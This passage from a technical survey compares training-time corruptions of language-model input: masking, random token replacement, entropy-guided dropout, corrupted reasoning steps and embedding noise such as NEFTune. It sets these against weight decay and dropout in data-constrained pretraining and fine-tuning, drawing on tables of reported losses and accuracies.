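tokens of fresh text, where a larger R means that repetition stays useful for longer. They estimate R at about 31 for ordinary generative models and about 500 for diffusion language models. After 100 epochs, the data would be worth about 31 times U to an ordinary model and 91 times U to a diffusion model. The formula flatters ordinary models, because D′ can never fall, whereas in practice their predictions on new text eventually get worse.

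A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly masked tokens using the words on both sides. The share of masked tokens varies from 0 to 1, so the model sees a different corrupted version of the same text in each epoch. To generate text, it starts with only masks and fills them in over several steps. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, estimate that such a model needs over 100 times as much training computation as an ordinary one to reach its best performance. This extra computation gave researchers a reason to test whether random masking alone would help ordinary models benefit from repeated text.

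### Masks, random tokens and distant targets

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of HiddenCut, made the widest comparison of these corruptions in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens of web text, about one-fortieth of the amount usually recommended for a model that size. They mainly measured validation loss, the average cross-entropy per token on intact text kept out of training.

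Token corruption has been combined with two other changes to the task. One reverses half of the texts, so that the model predicts them from right to left. The other varies how far ahead the model predicts. The target is the token i places ahead, where i is between 1 and 5 and has a probability proportional to e^(−(i−1)), so the target is still the next token 64% of the time. Special tokens at the start of the input indicate the direction and the distance.

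| Training | Lowest validation loss | Epoch of the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 4.015 | 16 |
| 15% masked | 3.910 | 28 |
| 30% masked | 3.923 | 40 |
| 5% replaced at random | 3.912 | 20 |
| 15% replaced at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| 30% replaced at random | 3.865 | 44 |
| Reversed order | 3.910 | 32 |
| Distant targets | 3.870 | 60 |
| Reversed order and distant targets | 3.841 | 44 |
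| 15% replaced and distant targets | 3.995 | 44 |
| 15% replaced, reversed order and distant targets | 3.879 | 292 |
| 5% replaced, reversed order and distant targets | 3.805 | 68 |

The best combination lowered perplexity from 55 to 45. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and it is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model has to choose among.

Random replacement did better than masking at both 15% and 30%. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because masks make the task easier by marking where information is missing, and because they never appear when the model is in use. They also describe the random tokens as plausible, but tokens drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary would mostly look out of place. Masking may also do worse because a model can treat masked texts differently from intact ones, and so continue to memorise the intact parts. With random replacement,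 it has to check every token against the context.

Predicting distant targets and replacing 15% of input tokens each worked well alone but badly together. When the model predicts a token three places ahead, it can't see the two tokens in between, so it depends heavily on the last few tokens it can see. The chance that none of the last five has been replaced is only 44% at a replacement rate of 15%, compared with 77% at 5%. Chen and colleagues explain that the target becomes almost unpredictable at the higher rate, so training on it teaches the model little.

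Some of this damage was temporary. Reducing the size of the training updates at the end of the run lowered the loss for this pair from 3.995 to 3.909. The same step changed the loss by at most 0.017 in the seven other configurations tested.

The lower loss did not clearly make the model more capable. On five multiple-choice tests, average accuracy was 41.0% without augmentation and 42.9% with the best combination, while guessing would give 40%. Most of the difference came from one test, COPA, on which the model trained without augmentation scored 50%, the same as chance. Chen and colleagues treat these scores only as supporting evidence.

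### The dispute over the ratio

Gao and colleagues reached a different conclusion about how many tokens to hide. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. With a token dropout ratio of 0.1, validation loss still began to rise during training, but with 0.3 and 0.5 it did not. Their highest setting, labelled 1.0, gave a worse loss at first but improved fastest later. They concluded that larger ratios make better use of the data.

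Ni and colleagues found the opposite with a model of 1 billion parameters trained for 96 epochs on 1 billion tokens. They masked between 10% and 90% of the input and measured performance on benchmarks. Masking 10% worked best, and very heavy masking made performance collapse.

The papers may disagree partly because they use "masking ratio" to mean different things. For a ratio of 1.0, Gao and colleagues drew a new ratio between 0 and 1 for each text, so they hid half the tokens on average, but less than 10% in one text out of ten. Their smaller ratios may also be upper limits. If so, "0.3" would mean an average of 0.15, the better of the two masking ratios that Chen and colleagues tested.

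The two groups also judged success differently, as Gao and colleagues looked at whether the loss eventually rose, while Chen and colleagues compared the lowest loss in each run. The results agree on the first measure, because raising the masking rate from 15% to 30% in the smaller study delayed the lowest loss from epoch 28 to epoch 40, although it did not reduce that loss. Gao and colleagues also used a model four times as large and 40 times as much text, which may have made heavier corruption worthwhile.

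A third experiment shows that the best ratio can depend on the choice of measure. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining a 0.6-billion-parameter model on a small collection of mathematical text. They drew each ratio at random between 0 and a maximum.

| Maximum ratio | Accuracy on mathematics (%) | Lowest validation loss | Epoch of the lowest loss |
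|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.3 | 0.704 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 44.9 | 0.692 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 44.9 | 0.689 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 43.8 | 0.680 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 42.7 | 0.670 | over 125 |

A developer choosing by validation loss would pick 0.4, the setting with the worst accuracy. The mismatch may arise because the loss averages over every token, whereas a single wrong digit can make a solution incorrect.

Ni and colleagues describe the opposite mismatch, in which validation loss rises while accuracy improves. In a multiple-choice test, accuracy depends only on how the model ranks the answers. Suppose the loss on the correct answer rises from 3.0 to 3.5 and the loss on a wrong one rises from 3.2 to 4.0. The model has become worse at predicting both, but it now prefers the correct answer by a wider margin. A rising validation loss therefore doesn't by itself show that a model needs more corruption.

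### Masking compared with other regularisation

Even if masking reduces overfitting, a developer could use a simpler method. Gao and colleagues compared masking with ordinary dropout and with weight decay, which shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at each training step. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the default weight decay of 0.1 | 46.83 |
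| Input masking | 47.98 |
| Diffusion language model | 48.08 |
| Weight decay of 0.5 | 49.95 |
| Ordinary dropout of 0.1 in the feed-forward layers | 51.30 |

Both standard methods beat input masking, although neither hides a whole word from the model. Nearly half of ordinary dropout's gain came from one benchmark, LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, but dropout also scored higher than masking on the other five benchmarks.

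Prabhudesai and colleagues trained a generative model with 140 million parameters for 50 epochs and found that masking tokens did not improve its validation loss. They blocked attention to the chosen tokens, whereas the other studies replaced them in the input. A transformer carries each token's vector forward at its own position, so the most recent token probably remained available for predicting the next one. That would make the corruption milder than in the other studies.

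Changing the token order worked better. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained models on up to 16 orders. Each additional order lowered the loss, and with 16 it approached that of a diffusion model. They conclude that diffusion models benefit mainly from learning to predict tokens in many orders. Gao and colleagues instead attribute the benefit to masking, because their ordinary model with masked inputs performed almost as well as their diffusion model.

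Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, suggest that both comparisons gave the ordinary model too little weight decay. With 257 million parameters, 100 million tokens and the default weight decay of 0.1, their ordinary model had a loss of 3.88 and their diffusion model 3.60. Much stronger weight decay removed diffusion's large advantage, with losses of 3.42 for the ordinary model and 3.48 for the diffusion model. This small difference does not show that the ordinary model was better, because the diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss.

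They then tested whether masking could add anything to strong weight decay. Like Cutoff, their method trains on both the original text x and a corrupted copy x̃:

L = L_next(x) + 0.4 L_next(x̃),

where L_next is the usual next-token loss and the program draws the masking ratio for each text from between 0 and 0.5. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the average loss over five runs from 3.347 to 3.317. It helped in every run at all five model sizes, though the gain was only about 0.006 in the smallest model. It also lowered the loss on computer code at every size.

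Xu and colleagues estimate that training on the masked copies was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The method needs two forward passes per step instead of one, but they had already tuned the number of epochs for the ordinary model, so repeating the text more often would not have produced the same gain. Accuracy changed little on most benchmarks. It rose most on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 45.1% to 55.3%. The starting score was below the 50% expected from guessing, so this is weak evidence of better understanding.

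These results make the larger gains in the 150-million-parameter experiments less impressive. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.033, while the best setting that Xu and colleagues found for a model of similar size was 0.8. In one run at that size, tuning the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs lowered the loss from 3.945 to 3.471, and then adding masked copies lowered it only slightly further, to 3.468. Random replacement might help more, since it did better than masking in the earlier comparison, but Xu and colleagues tested only masks.

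### Hiding predictable tokens

Wang and colleagues tried to make token dropout less destructive by choosing which tokens to hide. Their method, EntroDrop, calculates each token's entropy with the original model and hides only tokens from the most predictable half. This is almost the reverse of HiddenCut, which removes the words that receive the most attention. EntroDrop's choice fits the earlier argument that hiding a predictable token removes little information, but Wang and colleagues instead justify it by their finding that models learned predictable tokens quickly, while the loss on unpredictable ones fell and then rose as training continued.

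The method also increases the corruption gradually. At training step j, the maximum ratio is

r_max(j) = r_max / (1 + e^(−k(j − j₀))),

where j₀ is the step at which the maximum reaches half its final value and k controls how quickly it rises. Developers set j₀ near the point where an ordinary model begins to overfit. Hiding many tokens from the start made early learning slower.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after further pretraining on general text mixed with a small, repeated set of mathematical text. Only the mathematical text received token dropout.

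| Model | Ordinary | Weight decay | Ordinary dropout | Random token dropout | EntroDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 44.5 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 44.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 54.1 | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 50.6 | 51.6 | 51.4 | 51.1 | 51.8 |

EntroDrop had the highest average for all three models, but it beat weight decay by only 0.2 points on the largest one. Each score comes from the version of the model that did best on these same benchmarks, so all the scores are somewhat too high.

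The evidence that the choice of tokens matters is mixed. On the smallest model, hiding predictable tokens gave 45.3%, while hiding unpredictable tokens and hiding random tokens each gave 44.8%. If the loss of information were the main problem, hiding unpredictable tokens should have done worse than random dropout. On programming tasks, random token dropout raised the same model's accuracy from 29.0% to 32.9%, and EntroDrop reached 33.0%.

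### Masking steps of reasoning

In fine-tuning, developers can hide parts of a worked solution to teach a model to rely more on the question. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with mathematical problems in *Masked Thought*. They left each question intact and corrupted random tokens in the solution, but still trained the model to produce the full, correct solution.

They argue that ordinary fine-tuning encourages a model to copy from the most recent step, because every step in the training data is correct. When the model generates its own solutions, a recent step may be wrong. Hiding parts of the steps in the training data forces the model to use earlier text, including the question.

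The table shows how different corruptions affected Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Corruption during fine-tuning | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 41.6 |
| Half of all embedding values set to zero | 39.4 |
| 20% of the question's tokens set to zero | 36.3 |
| 40% of the solution's tokens replaced with the model's own predictions | 41.1 |
| 40% of the solution's tokens masked | 46.7 |
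| 40% of the solution's tokens replaced with random ones | 47.1 |

Corrupting the question lowered accuracy, probably because the question contains numbers that appear nowhere else. In the solution, replacing tokens with masks or random tokens helped, but replacing them with likely alternatives did not. *Masked Thought* concludes that corruption should remove as much of the chosen tokens' original meaning as possible.

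One test changed a number in a partly written solution. In the question, ducks lay 16 eggs and their owner eats three. The researchers started the solution with "16 − n", trying every digit from 0 to 9 for n, and recorded how often each model went on to calculate 16 − 3. The ordinary model did so in one case out of ten, as it would if it always copied n. The model trained with random replacements did so in all ten cases, and the one trained with masks in four.

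This was a single problem, but a larger test gave a similar result. When the researchers added irrelevant sentences to GSM8K questions, the ordinary model scored 48.0% and the model trained with corrupted solutions scored 59.2%. Training on additional solutions the model had generated itself gave almost the same accuracy on the original questions (47.6%), but only 52.2% when the irrelevant sentences were added.

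The best ratio depended on the kind of solution. The researchers used 0.4 for GSM8K but 0.1 or 0.2 for MATH, a set of competition problems whose solutions contain more formulas. On science and general reasoning tests, the change in average accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 2.5, depending on the model and training data. The method had no clear effect on general instructions that did not involve multi-step reasoning.

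*ClozeMath* (2025), which trains a model to fill in missing equations, criticises random masking for sometimes hiding information that a later step needs. In one example, the model has to predict "4*b=24" without the definition of b, so it may learn a false association between the remaining text and the equation. Hiding only predictable tokens, as EntroDrop does, could reduce this risk, since a definition is usually harder to predict than the routine algebra that follows. On a harder version of GSM8K, however, *ClozeMath* found only a slight difference between its own method and masked solutions.

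### Noise in the embeddings

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, use a much gentler corruption, which changes every token slightly and hides none. During fine-tuning, a program adds a random number to every entry of the L × d embedding matrix X:

X̃ = X + (α/√(Ld)) ε,

where each entry of ε lies between −1 and 1, and α sets the strength. Dividing by √(Ld) keeps the total amount of noise about the same for short and long texts. The model still learns to produce the original response, and receives no noise when in use.

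On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses to those of a reference model, NEFTune raised the score of Llama-2-7B from 29.8% to 64.7%. In the *Masked Thought* experiments, however, weak noise of this kind on every token lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, from 41.6% to 40.6%, and very strong noise lowered it to 1.8%. The AlpacaEval gain may therefore be due more to responses that judges like than to better reasoning.

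NEFTune adds the same kind of noise whatever the text. Cen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM*, train a small network T to choose it from the context. The program draws a short list of random numbers w, and the network turns it into a change to the embeddings:

X̃ = X + T(w, X).

The language model predicts the next token from X̃, and both networks are trained jointly. Unlike NEFTune, this method adds noise at inference as well as during training.

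The probability of the next token is now an average over every possible w, which is too hard to calculate exactly. A program could sample a few values of w and average the log-probabilities, but that average is lower than the logarithm of the average probability unless all the samples agree. Training would therefore favour a model on which the noise has no effect. Cen and colleagues correct for this by sampling a synthetic token from the model under separate noise and subtracting its log-probability from that of the real token. If the model is right, real and synthetic tokens follow the same distribution, so the two terms cancel on average and training leaves the weights unchanged on average.

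They trained several models on WikiText-2, a collection of English Wikipedia articles, and measured their perplexity on other kinds of text. The table gives the results for OPT, a family of models from Meta. Lower perplexity is better.

| Test text | Plain training | Word edits | NEFTune | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 145 | 159 | 150 | 129 |
| Web pages | 226 | 251 | 204 | 104 |
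| Stories | 164 | 179 | 160 | 121 |
| Computer code | 602 | 751 | 464 | 289 |
| German text | 604 | 602 | 491 | 235 |

Learned noise cut OPT's perplexity on German text by more than half, while word edits barely changed it. Word edits made perplexity worse in the other 14 of the 15 comparisons across OPT, Qwen3 and GPT-Neo. The correction with synthetic tokens made little difference. Without it, OPT's perplexity on German text was 242 instead of 235.

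The published results also include a WikiText-103 column, which is identical to the WikiText-2 column in every row. The two datasets share the same test articles, so the WikiText-103 column probably repeats the same test and adds no evidence.

Learned noise had a much smaller advantage over NEFTune on the other models. Perplexity on German text fell from 127 to 117 for Qwen3 and from 131 to 127 for GPT-Neo. On computer code, GPT-Neo had slightly lower perplexity with NEFTune (26) than with learned noise (28), although Cen and colleagues state that their method had the lowest perplexity in every setting.

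In a separate experiment with OPT and GPT-Neo on German text, adding learned noise only during training provided most of the benefit. Adding it during use as well helped a little more, but adding it only during use worked much less well. On familiar text, the method improved OPT's predictions of Wikipedia articles but lowered its Mauve score from 0.77 to 0.62. Mauve measures how closely generated text resembles human writing, on a scale from 0 to 1.
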